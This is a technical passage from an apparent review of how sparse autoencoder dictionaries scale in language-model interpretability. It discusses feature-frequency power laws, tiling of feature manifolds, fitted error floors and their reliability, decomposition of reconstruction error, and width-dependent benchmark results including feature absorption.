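In the simplest case, a feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength. When present, it adds 1 to the loss if the dictionary has no latent for it and λ if it has one, where λ is the sparsity penalty. A second latent for the same feature doesn't reduce the loss further. If feature i is present with probability p_i, its first latent lowers the expected loss by p_i(1 − λ), so the best dictionary of N latents has one for each of the N most common features. Wider dictionaries therefore add features in order of frequency, which agrees with the census of named concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

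If the frequencies follow a power law, p_i ∝ i^(−(1+α)) with α above zero, the features without a latent contribute

Σ_{i>N} i^(−(1+α)) ≈ N^(−α)/α

The removable loss therefore falls as N^(−α). The penalty on the learned features remains as a constant, but that constant can't be the floor in Gao's law, because TopK training has no such penalty.

This derivation also has nothing corresponding to k. Each new latent adds its own frequency to L0, so the number of active latents rises with width. TopK experiments instead hold k fixed as width grows, and the measured width exponent is larger when k is larger. If α describes only how common the subject model's features are, it shouldn't depend on k.

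*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), whose lead author was Michaud, used the same reasoning earlier. In that paper, a language model learns discrete skills, called quanta, and its loss falls as a power law as the model grows.

### When a feature can use many latents

Some features have more than one dimension. For example, language models represent the days of the week roughly as a circle. Such a curved set of points is called a feature manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. Four latents, one in each direction along the two axes, can reconstruct every point. But a point halfway between two axes needs two activations of 0.71, which add up to 1.41, while a latent pointing at it would need a single activation of 1. Extra latents therefore reduce the penalty, and the loss could keep falling until there were dozens of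 them, which Michaud and colleagues call tiling.

To see what tiling does to scaling, suppose that every feature's loss falls as L(n) = n^(−β). Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, had already solved this problem for neural networks that divide their capacity among separate clusters of data. For a dictionary, the solution goes as follows:

1. At the best allocation, one more latent is equally useful for every feature that has any. The gain from adding it to feature i is βp_i n_i^(−(1+β)), so n_i is proportional to i^(−γ), with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).
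2. The allocation stops at the rank D where n_i has fallen to about 1. D is the number of features found, and n_i ≈ (D/i)^γ.
3. Adding up the n_i must give N. If α is below β, γ is less than 1 and the sum is about D/(1 − γ), so D grows in proportion to N. If β is below α, γ is greater than 1 and the sum is a constant times D^γ, so D grows only as N^(1/γ).

| Quantity | α below β | β below α |
|---|---|---|
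| Features found | ∝ N | ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)) |
| Loss | ∝ N^(−α) | ∝ N^(−β) |
| Frequency of the rarest feature found | ∝ N^(−(1+α)) | ∝ N^(−(1+β)) |
| Share of latents on the most common feature | shrinks towards zero | stays constant |

When α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the number of features found grows as N^0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide finds about five times as many features, and one a hundred times as wide finds 25 times as many. With these values, about a third of all latents go to the most common feature, and about 70% go to the ten most common. The loss falls by only 11% for each tenfold increase in width.

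Brill tested the mathematics on simulated clusters, using a form of nearest-neighbor regression in place of a neural network. Among 2,000 random ways of dividing 500 units of capacity, the best were close to the predicted optimum. Loss curves calculated from 50 simulated datasets also matched the theory. These results confirm the derivation in a setting built to satisfy its assumptions, but they do not show that a sparse dictionary satisfies them.

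### How one feature could absorb most of a dictionary

A single multi-dimensional feature can take up most of a dictionary's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated how latents are allocated among features, with α = 0.5. They assumed that only the most common feature improves gradually with extra latents and that every other feature needs exactly one. With β far below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the remaining 97 million latents all went to the most common feature.

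Their result can be checked by hand. Latents should go to the common feature until the next one would help more by covering a new feature, which happens when βn₁^(−(1+β)) equals D^(−(1+α)). With β = 0.05 and 100 million latents, D is about 2.9 million. Under the same condition, the share of latents that go to separate features is about 31% at 16,384 latents and 11% at 1 million. If dictionaries behave this way, the problem would be easy to miss at the sizes most researchers train.

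### Which shapes absorb latents

β depends on the shape of the feature, so Michaud and colleagues trained dictionaries on one artificial shape at a time. They used 12,000 training steps with 2,048 points in each, and tried both ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries.

On hollow spheres, where every point is at the same distance from the center, the loss fell gradually. On higher-dimensional spheres, it kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. Between 100 and 10,000 latents, the measured β was about 0.05 for spheres of dimension 6 to 8, the value used in the example above.

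When the distance from the center varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead leveled off at about twice as many latents as the shape had dimensions. This is the number needed for one latent in each direction along every axis, so the dictionaries had probably learned a set of axes and gained nothing from additional latents.

A likely reason is how these encoders select latents. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when the activation's projection onto its encoder direction exceeds a threshold. On a hollow sphere, a high threshold selects a small patch around one direction. If distance from the origin varies, a vector of length 2 at 60 degrees from the latent's direction has the same projection as a vector of length 1 along it. A threshold can't separate the two, so the latent can't specialize in a small patch.

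Varying distance is more realistic, because a feature can be present more or less strongly. Michaud and colleagues think this result is probably the strongest argument against the harmful regime. However, they note that a low-dimensional feature might "ripple" through many other dimensions, and they don't know how that would affect scaling.

The tests also did not cover TopK encoders, which compare latents with one another instead of with a fixed threshold. The latent with the closest direction can therefore be selected at any distance from the center, so TopK dictionaries might keep tiling shapes on which ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries saturate. This gap matters because Gao's law and several of the other fits come from TopK dictionaries.

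### Estimating α from firing frequencies

Nobody can observe the frequencies of a subject model's features directly, so Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fire and measured the slope on logarithmic axes between the 100th and the 10,000th latent. The slope was −0.74 for a dictionary with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000. They write that if each latent stood for one feature, these slopes would imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7.

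The paper defines frequency as p_i ∝ i^(−(1+α)), so the log-log slope is −(1 + α), and the two measurements give α = −0.26 and α = −0.43. The published estimate of α doesn't follow from this definition and appears to leave out the 1.

The correction changes the conclusion. With β = 0.05, an α of 0.5 to 0.7 puts dictionaries well inside the harmful regime. A negative α is below any positive β, so the number of features found would grow as fast as width.

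But a negative α also undermines the explanation of the power law. The formula N^(−α) would then give a loss that rises with width, but it no longer applies because the sum over features doesn't converge. The slope can therefore hold only for a finite list of features, and most of the loss comes from the rare ones. At slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, learning the most common 1% of such a list would remove only 14% and 30% of the removable loss, respectively. Each doubling of width would reduce the loss by a larger percentage than the last, so the loss would not follow a straight line on logarithmic axes. Either the frequencies fall more steeply among rarer features than in the measured range, or latents' firing rates are a poor guide to how often features occur.

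Other measurements give different values. Peter and Søgaard found slopes between −1.00 and −1.20 in the central part of the ranking for their three TopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, which implies an α between 0 and 0.2. The curve was flatter for wider dictionaries, as in Gemma Scope, and dropped sharply among the rarest latents. They measured frequencies on only 100,000 tokens, too few to count a latent that fires once in a million, so part of that drop may come from the small sample.

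Michaud and colleagues also estimate α, though they call the estimate highly speculative. If features are the quanta of language-model scaling, α should equal the exponent with which a language model's loss falls as its parameter count grows. Published values of this exponent are 0.07, from Kaplan and colleagues, and 0.34, from Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Basis for α | Implied α | Growth in features found for ten times the width, if β = 0.05 |
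|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope slopes, as published | 0.5 to 0.7 | 5.0 to 4.1 times |
| Gemma Scope slopes, by the definition | −0.43 to −0.26 | 10 times |
| TopK slopes from Peter and Søgaard | 0 to 0.2 | 10 to 7.5 times |
| Language-model scaling | 0.07 to 0.34 | 9.6 to 6.1 times |

After the correction, every row implies a milder problem than the published estimate, and two rows are consistent with no problem. For comparison, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial features, defaults to a Zipf-type power law for how often features fire.

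Vision models may be different. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) reports frequency exponents of 1.20 to 2.32 for a vision dictionary on seven image collections, which would put α between 0.2 and 1.3. These exponents are based on the number of images in which a latent fires at least once, so they aren't directly comparable with exponents based on counts per token.

Tiling would also change the measured slope. A tiled feature's occurrences are spread over its latents, so each latent fires less often than the feature. In the example with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, this nearly cancels the differences between features. If each feature activates one latent at a time, firing rates in a dictionary of 16,384 latents would differ by less than a factor of two. In Gemma Scope, firing rates fall by a factor of 14 to 30 between the 100th and the 10,000th latent. This is evidence that not every feature is tiled,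 although a dictionary that tiles only some features could still produce the observed slopes.

### Signs of tiling in trained dictionaries

If thousands of latents tile one low-dimensional shape, many of them should have nearly identical decoder directions. Michaud and colleagues therefore measured the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbor's in Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The similarities were higher than for random directions, but few were extremely high. In some dictionaries, 10 to 100 latents had a neighbor with similarity above 0.97.

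They examined these latents in one dictionary of 262,000. In every pair, the neighbor was dead over more than 250 million tokens, so the two latents weren't covering different parts of one shape. Many of the surviving latents responded to single digits or letters. They speculate that the dictionary may have begun to tile a shape during training before the sparsity penalty eliminated one latent from each pair.

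A ReLU dictionary with 7,680 latents for the vision network Inception-v1 looked more crowded, with a meaningful fraction of latents very close to a neighbor. These latents could simply be duplicates, which the L1 penalty does little to discourage.

The lack of crowding in Gemma Scope is good evidence against dense tiling of circles and other shapes with very few dimensions. It is weaker evidence against dense tiling of shapes with more dimensions. By a rough calculation, 10,000 directions spread over a sphere in eight dimensions would have nearest neighbors with a similarity of about 0.8 to 0.95, so a dictionary could contain such a group without any pairs above 0.97.

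Bhalla, Fel, McGrath and colleagues give another reason to doubt the test in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). They took three latents for each of three known manifolds (colors, days and temperature) and tried to recover the groups using different measures of similarity between latents. Comparing decoder directions did not separate the groups, and measures based on which latents are active together worked best.

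The same study provides the most direct evidence that real features use extra latents. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of dictionary on layer 19 of Llama-3.1 8B, with widths of 8 and 16 times the activation dimension. For each known manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, then leveled off. On the manifold for years, some latents responded to the final digit and others to the decade.

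A manifold therefore takes more latents than the smallest set that could span it, but apparently not an unlimited number. Scaling depends on whether the number of latents per manifold grows with dictionary size, and two widths are too few to fit a growth law. The number of latents per manifold also depends on k, the number active for each input. In artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, TopK dictionaries represented each shape most compactly at around k = 4 and spread it over many redundant latents when k was larger.

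Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that tiling is one reason different training runs learn different latents, since many tilings can represent the same shape equally well. Gerasimov's unstable latents fit this pattern.

### What the measured exponents imply

In the allocation model, the loss exponent equals the smaller of α and β. Gao's exponent for GPT-4 is 0.16 at k = 32, and several other fits give higher values. If those fits describe the model's loss, α and β must both be at least as large as the fitted exponent, so β cannot be 0.05 for all features. A few features could still have a β that low, because an error that falls by only 11% for every tenfold increase in width is easy to mistake for part of the floor.

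According to the table of the two regimes, the concept census's threshold of about one over the number of alive latents would fit either an α close to zero or a β close to zero with a much larger α, so the census can't distinguish between these cases.

Brill also derived how loss falls with the amount of data, which allows another check. If finding new features is the bottleneck, the data exponent is α/(1 + α). If approximating their shapes is the bottleneck, it equals β, the same as the width exponent. Koriagin's fit for Llama-3.1 8B has a width exponent of 0.486, so the data exponent should be 0.33 in the first case. The fitted data exponent is 0.477, nearly equal to the width exponent, which looks more like the second case. But the second case would require an α above 0.9, higher than any language-model estimate in the table. The comparison is only suggestive because Koriagin's data term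 also reflects how long the dictionaries trained.

### Alternatives to separate, unrelated features

Brill takes the frequency distribution from percolation theory rather than fitting it to measurements. Percolation theory describes the clusters that form when sites on a grid are filled at random. At the critical density, where a single cluster begins to span the grid, a high-dimensional grid gives α = 1 and clusters with an intrinsic dimension of 4. Above that density, one cluster dominates and the loss depends mainly on its dimension.

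That last case resembles the single curved surface in *The Geometric Wall*. Brill's formula for a piecewise linear approximation gives the same exponent estimated earlier for such a surface, 4 divided by its intrinsic dimension. The disagreement is over whether activations are better described as sums of many rare features or as points on one surface. Both kinds of data can produce a slow power law, so we can't tell which description is better from the shape of a loss curve alone.

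Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, add a hierarchy to the clusters. Each cluster splits repeatedly into two subclusters, with a latent variable of the data at every split, much as animals divide into classes and species. Brill and Carlson argue that if the data were purely sparse, widening a dictionary would only add new features. In practice, broad dictionary latents also split into narrower ones, which suggests that the features form a hierarchy.

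If features form a hierarchy, the features a dictionary finds should be counted differently. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, if a dictionary had eleven latents for San Francisco instead of one, the ten extra latents would have failed to find new features. In a hierarchy, the eleven latents could represent real subcategories, each rarer than the category above it. Because the hierarchy in artificial data is known, training dictionaries of several widths on such data could show how many of the added latents match true subcategories and how many only divide a shape more finely.

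## What the remaining error consists of

Gao and colleagues needed a floor to fit their results well but had not expected one. A language model's loss has a floor because text is partly unpredictable, whereas an arbitrarily wide autoencoder could reproduce every activation exactly. There are four main candidates for the error that width doesn't seem to remove:

- **Unstructured noise.** Part of each activation is spread evenly over many directions, so a few latents can't capture it.
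- **Very rare features.** The subject model uses features that are too rare for dictionaries of the tested widths to learn.
- **Structure that a sparse sum expresses badly.** Examples are features active on nearly every token and the curved surfaces studied in *The Geometric Wall*.
- **A poor encoder.** The decoder contains suitable directions, but the encoder picks the wrong latents or gives them the wrong values.

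Several of these explanations could be true at once. If rare features cause the error, wider dictionaries and more data should eventually reduce it. The other three causes require either a different kind of dictionary or accepting the error.

### The noise experiment

Gao hypothesizes that activations are made of components with different amounts of structure, and that error falls more slowly with dictionary width for the less structured ones. Gaussian noise is the extreme case. When Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on it, the error fell roughly as n^(−0.04), where n is the width, compared with n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 small's activations, which have the same number of dimensions. At an exponent of −0.04, making a dictionary 128 times as wide reduces the error by only 18%, and halving the error takes about 34 million times the width. Such an error would be hard to distinguish from a constant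 in any feasible sweep.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives a related theorem for a dictionary whose directions are all at right angles to each other. If variation is spread evenly over d dimensions, a TopK code captures at most about k ln d / d of it. For k = 32, this limit is 28% in 768 dimensions and 6.5% in 4,096.

Noise in the activations would therefore produce nearly a floor in the error. The experiment doesn't show that real activations contain noise, since any component with a small enough exponent would have the same effect.

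### Splitting the error into two parts

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error vectors themselves. They used the public Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and the Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama-3.1 8B. For each dictionary, the method is as follows:

1. Collect about 247,000 activations, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each text because they are easier to reconstruct.
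2. Compute the error e = x − x̂ for each activation.
3. On 150,000 of them, fit the linear map B that best predicts e from x. Call Bx the linear error and e − Bx the nonlinear error.
4. On the rest, measure how much of the error B predicts, and how much of the activations' variance x̂ + Bx still leaves unexplained.

The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and less for dictionaries with more latents or a higher L0. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60, the predicted and unpredicted parts of the error were roughly equal. The squared length of the error was easier to predict from x, with an R² mostly between 0.7 and 0.95, though lower in the first and last few layers. The map's predictions of the error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with x. The similarity would have been near 1 if the map were only undoing shrinkage.

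The main finding is that the nonlinear error at two middle layers (layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model) stayed approximately constant at a fixed L0 as width grew from 16,384 to about 1 million latents. Nearly all of the improvement came from the linear part of the error. At the four other layers tested, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, but there were too few dictionaries to be sure. The wider Gemma Scope dictionaries were also further from convergence, which could have hidden a decline in nonlinear error at the two middle layers.

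Engels and colleagues explain the pattern with three sources of error:

error = features without a latent + a dense component + error introduced by the dictionary

The first two are parts of x, so a linear map can recover them if they lie in different directions from the learned features. The third comes from the nonlinear encoder, so it should be mostly in the nonlinear error. When they fitted a power law with a floor to the total error, the floor was higher than the constant nonlinear error, and they attribute the difference to the dense component. If they are right, very little of the floor comes from features that a wider dictionary would learn.

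### How clean the split is

They tested this interpretation using a dictionary's own reconstructions as artificial activations. They removed latents to imitate a narrower dictionary and added noise to both the activations and the reconstructions. Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the activation noise, and their estimate of the introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the reconstruction noise.

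However, the test failed on sums of random directions. With 100,000 directions in a 4,000-dimensional space and about 100 active at a time, the estimated nonlinear error depended on how many features were missing, even without noise.

This failure matters for the rare-feature explanation because a single linear map can't separate a million missing features from learned ones that share the same few thousand dimensions. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a linear map needs a layer width nearly quadratic in the number of features active at once to read back every combination of them. Sparse optimization can succeed with a width proportional to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor. Missing features that overlap heavily with learned ones could therefore appear in the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues treat that error as only an upper bound on what the dictionary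 introduces.

The two parts were also fairly similar. New dictionaries trained on each part explained 46% of the variance in the linear error and 41% in the nonlinear error. Latents from the linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher on automated interpretability. Engels and colleagues expected differences in this direction, but these are too small to show that the nonlinear error contains no unlearned features.

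### Better encoders

An SAE's encoder computes each latent's value in a single pass, whereas classical sparse coding searches for the best combination of latents for each input. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the encoder as trading some precision for speed. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the encoder avoids this loss only if it is expressive enough and trained well enough to find an optimal code for every activation. An encoder with one linear layer and a threshold usually doesn't meet this condition.

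To measure how much error this causes, Engels and colleagues replaced the encoders of the layer-20 dictionaries with gradient pursuit, a greedy search that builds up a code step by step using the same decoder. They kept the number of active latents per token exactly the same as with the original encoder. The unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, about as much as it would if a dictionary were made 50% wider at a slope of 0.1. The nonlinear error barely changed.

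A bad choice of latents therefore causes a small part of the error for these decoders. The result is less informative about dictionaries in general, because each decoder was trained to work with its original encoder. A decoder trained with the greedy search from the start might learn different directions, and the search doesn't always find the best code.

### Tokens that are hard for every dictionary

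Much of the error comes from the same tokens whatever the dictionary's width. Engels and colleagues could predict a token's squared error in a wide dictionary well by multiplying its squared error in a narrower one by a constant, the same for all tokens. The prediction was less accurate when the widths were far apart.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) compares SAEs on attention outputs with Lorsa, a sparse replacement for the attention heads. On three layers of Pythia-160M, the two methods' errors rose and fell together from token to token. This suggests that some activations are inherently hard for sparse dictionaries, and the paper mentions extremely rare features and nonlinear or dense components as possible reasons.

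Another possibility is that these tokens have more active features than the k the dictionary is allowed to use. Gao and colleagues suggest this for tokens late in a text. If k is fixed, the excess features would stay in the error however wide the dictionary is. This fits their joint law, in which the floor falls as k rises.

*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found an extreme case at layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, where fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the squared error. These tokens have massive activations, with vectors 10 to 100 times longer than those of other tokens, and the dictionaries reconstructed them badly. For every other model in the study, leaving such tokens out changed the explained variance by less than 0.03. An error floor fitted to the Qwen3 dictionaries with these tokens included would almost entirely reflect the first token of each text.

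### How much the errors damage predictions

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, found that removing the remaining error from the activations does a lot of harm, so the error is not just noise that the subject model ignores. He used public dictionaries of 24,576 latents for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. For each token, he replaced the activation with its reconstruction and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. He then did the same with a random point at the same distance from the original activation.

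The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. For attention outputs the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Changing an activation's length to that of its reconstruction had almost no effect, so shrinkage was not the cause of the gap. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token, so it was not caused by errors accumulating over many tokens. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as a random point, and many were far worse. The size of the gap did not correlate with how common a token was.

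One of Gurnee's hypotheses was that the comparison was unfair. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random step goes mostly in directions that the model hardly uses. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) tested this with more realistic steps, along the difference between two real activations or between two random vectors with the same covariance as real ones. The dictionaries' errors were not unusually harmful on average compared with these steps. At layer 6, the errors did almost exactly as much damage as the covariance-matched steps, although results at other layers varied considerably.

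The errors lie in directions that matter to the model, though they are not especially damaging. Engels and colleagues found that adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. This is good evidence that neither part is mainly noise with little effect on the model's predictions.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a 2025 post on Gemma 2 2B, examines what the error does in one task, choosing the right verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Removing the residual-stream errors hurt performance much more than removing the errors of the attention and MLP dictionaries. Transferring the errors from a prompt with a different subject pushed the model towards the other verb form, so the errors carried information about the particular prompt.

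The post hypothesizes that a feature can form over several layers, and that a dictionary for one layer misses the partly formed version. Experiments by Engels and colleagues provide some support for this, since reconstructions from the preceding components predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. The post describes its own results as preliminary, and its experiments don't separate linear from nonlinear error.

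### The rare-feature account

In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic argued that most of a model's features may be too rare for any current dictionary to find. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has latents for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but Claude also has information about coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighborhood has at least a hundred such things, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary found. Memorized passages of text might add many more. Olah compared these features to dark matter and thought those below some frequency might be impossible to find without a large gain in efficiency.

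A dictionary can miss a very large number of features without having a large error, because each one is rarely active. For a rough estimate, suppose there are 1.2 billion features, all equally strong when active, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law. A dictionary of the 12 million most common ones would leave about 21% of the variance unexplained, which is close to the floor for GPT-4 at k = 32. But doubling the width of that dictionary would reduce the unexplained variance by 15%, compared with 6% for doubling a dictionary of 16,384 latents, so the curve would get steeper instead of leveling off.

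Rare features can therefore explain a large error more easily than a floor. To produce a floor, they would have to form a separate group, such as memorized facts, that is much rarer than any feature the tested dictionaries learn. Alternatively, the dictionaries might have been trained on too few examples of the rare features to learn them, in which case more width would not help without more data.

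The best evidence for missing features comes from specialized dictionaries. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU dictionaries on layer 20 activations from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. At the same L0, these dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's. They also had less linear error, and a larger share of their remaining error was nonlinear.

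We would expect this if general dictionaries lack latents for specialist features. But medical exam questions are also much less varied than general text, and a dictionary trained on them can benefit from learning their format, so the gain is an upper limit on the contribution of rare medical features.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

| Account | Effect of a much wider dictionary with enough data | Another observation that would support it |
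|---|---|---|
| Unstructured noise | Error barely falls | Random vectors with the same covariance can replace the error without harming predictions |
| Very rare features | Error keeps falling, especially on text about rare subjects | Many of the new latents respond to rare things that a person can name |
| Dense or curved structure | Error falls slowly | Adding a small dense component or multi-dimensional latents removes much of the error |
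| Poor encoder | Error remains | Training with a better search for latents lowers the error substantially |

The existing results most clearly count against the idea that the remaining error is ignorable noise and, for ordinary decoders, the idea that the encoder is its main cause. They don't show how much of the error comes from rare features and how much from dense or curved structure. Training wider dictionaries may not be enough to find out, because a wider dictionary can use its extra latents to cover a multi-dimensional feature more finely as well as to represent rare features. One would also have to check what the new latents respond to.

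### How far to trust a fitted floor

No run reaches the floor, so its value depends on the formula chosen to extend the curve. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the error has two components and no floor:

L = 0.2 m^(−0.26) + 0.1 m^(−0.04)

where m is the width relative to the narrowest dictionary in the sweep. The exponents are those for GPT-2 small and for Gaussian noise. Over a 256-fold range of widths, the error falls from 0.30 to 0.127. A power law with a floor of 0.062 and an exponent of 0.23 matches this curve to within about 0.0003 throughout the range, far less than the differences one would expect between training runs. The true error drops below the supposed floor only when the dictionary is about 1.3 million times as wide as the narrowest one.

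Real fits also depend on the formula used. Gao and colleagues report a floor of 0.09 in their compute law for GPT-4, but the floor in their joint law is 0.20 at k = 32 and about 0.15 at k = 1,000. The joint law describes dictionaries trained to convergence, so additional training can't explain the lower floor. At least one of the floors must be wrong as a limit. The width exponents in *The Geometric Wall* also depended heavily on whether the fit included a floor.

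Undertraining the widest dictionaries also raises a fitted floor. This could distort the dense component estimated by Engels and colleagues, which is a fitted floor minus the nonlinear error, both measured on Gemma Scope's unevenly trained dictionaries.

A fitted floor is weak evidence of how much of a model sparse dictionaries can never capture. It is still useful for predicting the error of a dictionary a few times wider than those in the sweep, where the competing formulas nearly agree.

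## Benchmarks of whether wider dictionaries are more useful

The scaling laws predict how well a dictionary reconstructs activations, but people train dictionaries to find interpretable latents, detect concepts and change a model's behavior. Gao and colleagues therefore measured several other properties of their TopK dictionaries, and later benchmarks added more. Some of these scores improve with width, some barely change and some get worse.

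### Prediction loss and its compute equivalent

The measure closest to reconstruction error is the subject model's prediction loss when reconstructions replace its activations. Gao and colleagues found that, at fixed k, the increase in this loss follows a clean power law in the normalized MSE as the width changes. Within such a series, lowering the error therefore improves predictions by a predictable amount, and if the error has a floor, so does the added loss. Raising k well above its training value breaks this relation because it worsens the MSE more than the predictions.

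It is hard to judge whether a given increase in loss is large. The usual score, loss recovered, compares it with the increase from setting the activation to zero. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed up to that layer, so even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. Gao instead measures how much pretraining compute would produce a model with the same loss. The 16-million-latent dictionary's loss recovered is 98.2%, but GPT-4 with the dictionary in place only matches a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

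An invented example shows how both numbers can be right. Suppose a model's loss is 1.6, and zeroing the activation raises it to 11.6. A reconstruction that gives a loss of 1.78 recovers 98.2% of the difference. But a language model's loss falls slowly with training compute C. If it falls as C^(−0.05), a model with a loss of 1.78 takes only about 12% as much compute to train as one with a loss of 1.6.

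The compute measure is easier to interpret, but it requires knowing the losses of comparable models trained with less compute, which outsiders rarely do for a commercial model. Gao and colleagues give the figure for only one dictionary, so we don't know how it changes with width.

### Known concepts, explanations and ablations

Three further measures test the latents themselves, mostly on GPT-2 small:

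- **Probing.** For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, Gao's team fitted a one-variable classifier to every latent and recorded the loss of the best one.
- **Explanations.** An algorithm looked for the shortest token patterns that activate a latent. Precision is the share of pattern matches on which the latent is active, and recall is the share of the latent's activations that the patterns match.
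- **Ablation sparsity.** The team removed one latent at a time and recorded the change in the model's score for every possible output token, at the current position and later ones. They then calculated how many of these scores the removal effectively changed. For a typical latent this was 10% to 14% of them, compared with 60% for a single coordinate of the residual stream.

All three generally improved with width. Part of the probing gain could come from selection, because a wider dictionary has more latents from which to pick the best one. Training length also matters, because latents for the tested concepts began to develop in the 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary only after about 10 billion tokens. A short run could therefore make a wide dictionary look worse than it is.

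The best k differed across the three measures, though probing and ablation sparsity both got worse at k = 512. Explanations appeared to improve in a dictionary with k = 512 and only 2,048 latents only because many of its latents were active on so many tokens that their activity was trivial to predict.

Gao and colleagues also measured how explanations affect prediction loss. They replaced each latent's value with the value its token patterns predicted, decoded the result and ran GPT-2 on it. Wider and sparser dictionaries gave a lower loss. This is stronger evidence that wider dictionaries are more useful than explanation scores alone provide, since the loss penalizes a dictionary whose explainable latents account for little of what the model does. But token patterns can express only very simple explanations.

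### SAEBench results by width

*SAEBench* covers seven dictionary types at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, mainly on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Besides loss recovered and absorption, it includes six tests:

- Automated interpretability: a language model writes an explanation of a latent, then uses it to predict which texts activate the latent.
- Sparse probing: a classifier has to recognize a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from one or a few latents.
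- Spurious correlation removal (SCR): a classifier learns from biased data in which, for example, every professor is male and every nurse female. The test removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much better the classifier then recognizes profession.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP): removing the latents for one class should damage the classifier for that class and leave the others alone.
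- RAVEL: changing a few latents should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its belief that Parisians speak French.
- Unlearning: suppressing latents should remove knowledge of hazardous biology but preserve unrelated knowledge.

For the measures with a clear trend, the scores changed as follows:

| Measure | Wider dictionary | More active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better for all types | Better |
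| Automated interpretability | Better for all types | Often worse |
| Absorption | Worse for all types, but only slightly for Matryoshka | Better |
| SCR | Worse for most types, better for Matryoshka | Best at moderate L0 |
| TPP | Worse in Gemma Scope | Better |
| Probing with one latent | Little difference | Best at moderate L0 |

The Gemma Scope dictionaries, with up to 1 million latents, showed the same trends in loss recovered, interpretability, absorption and SCR. Unlearning scores depended heavily on the layer, and at the deepest layer tested in each Gemma model they were close to zero at every width.

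The trends in the table have exceptions. ReLU dictionaries also improved on SCR between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, though they started with the lowest scores of any type. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka dictionaries had no advantage on SCR, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics only weakly.

The rise in interpretability scores is weaker evidence than it looks. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every use of "stop" is too broad but can still score well, and they expect this problem to grow as latents become more specific. The *SAEBench* version tests each explanation on four texts that activate the latent and ten random ones. The random texts will rarely contain a near miss such as "stop" on its own, so the test rarely catches an explanation that is too broad. *SAEBench*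 also reports that dictionaries for a randomly initialized Pythia-1B scored only slightly lower on interpretability than those for the trained model.

### Feature absorption

Absorption is the most specific way a wider dictionary can be less useful. *A is for Absorption* examines the earlier example, in which a latent for tokens starting with S fails to activate on "short". The example comes from a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 latents for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. The separate "short" latent is only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S".

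Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Removing this latent no longer had a significant effect once the "starts with S" component was subtracted from its direction. The dictionary therefore still represented the first letter, but in a latent where someone looking for words starting with S would not expect it.

Training favors this because it lowers L0 without hurting reconstruction. Suppose a general feature is present on 25% of tokens, and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. If each feature had its own latent, the average L0 would be 0.30. If the general latent instead stays off whenever the specific one is active, and the specific latent's direction includes both features, L0 falls to 0.25 and the reconstruction is still perfect. In an experiment with these frequencies, an SAE learned this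 arrangement.

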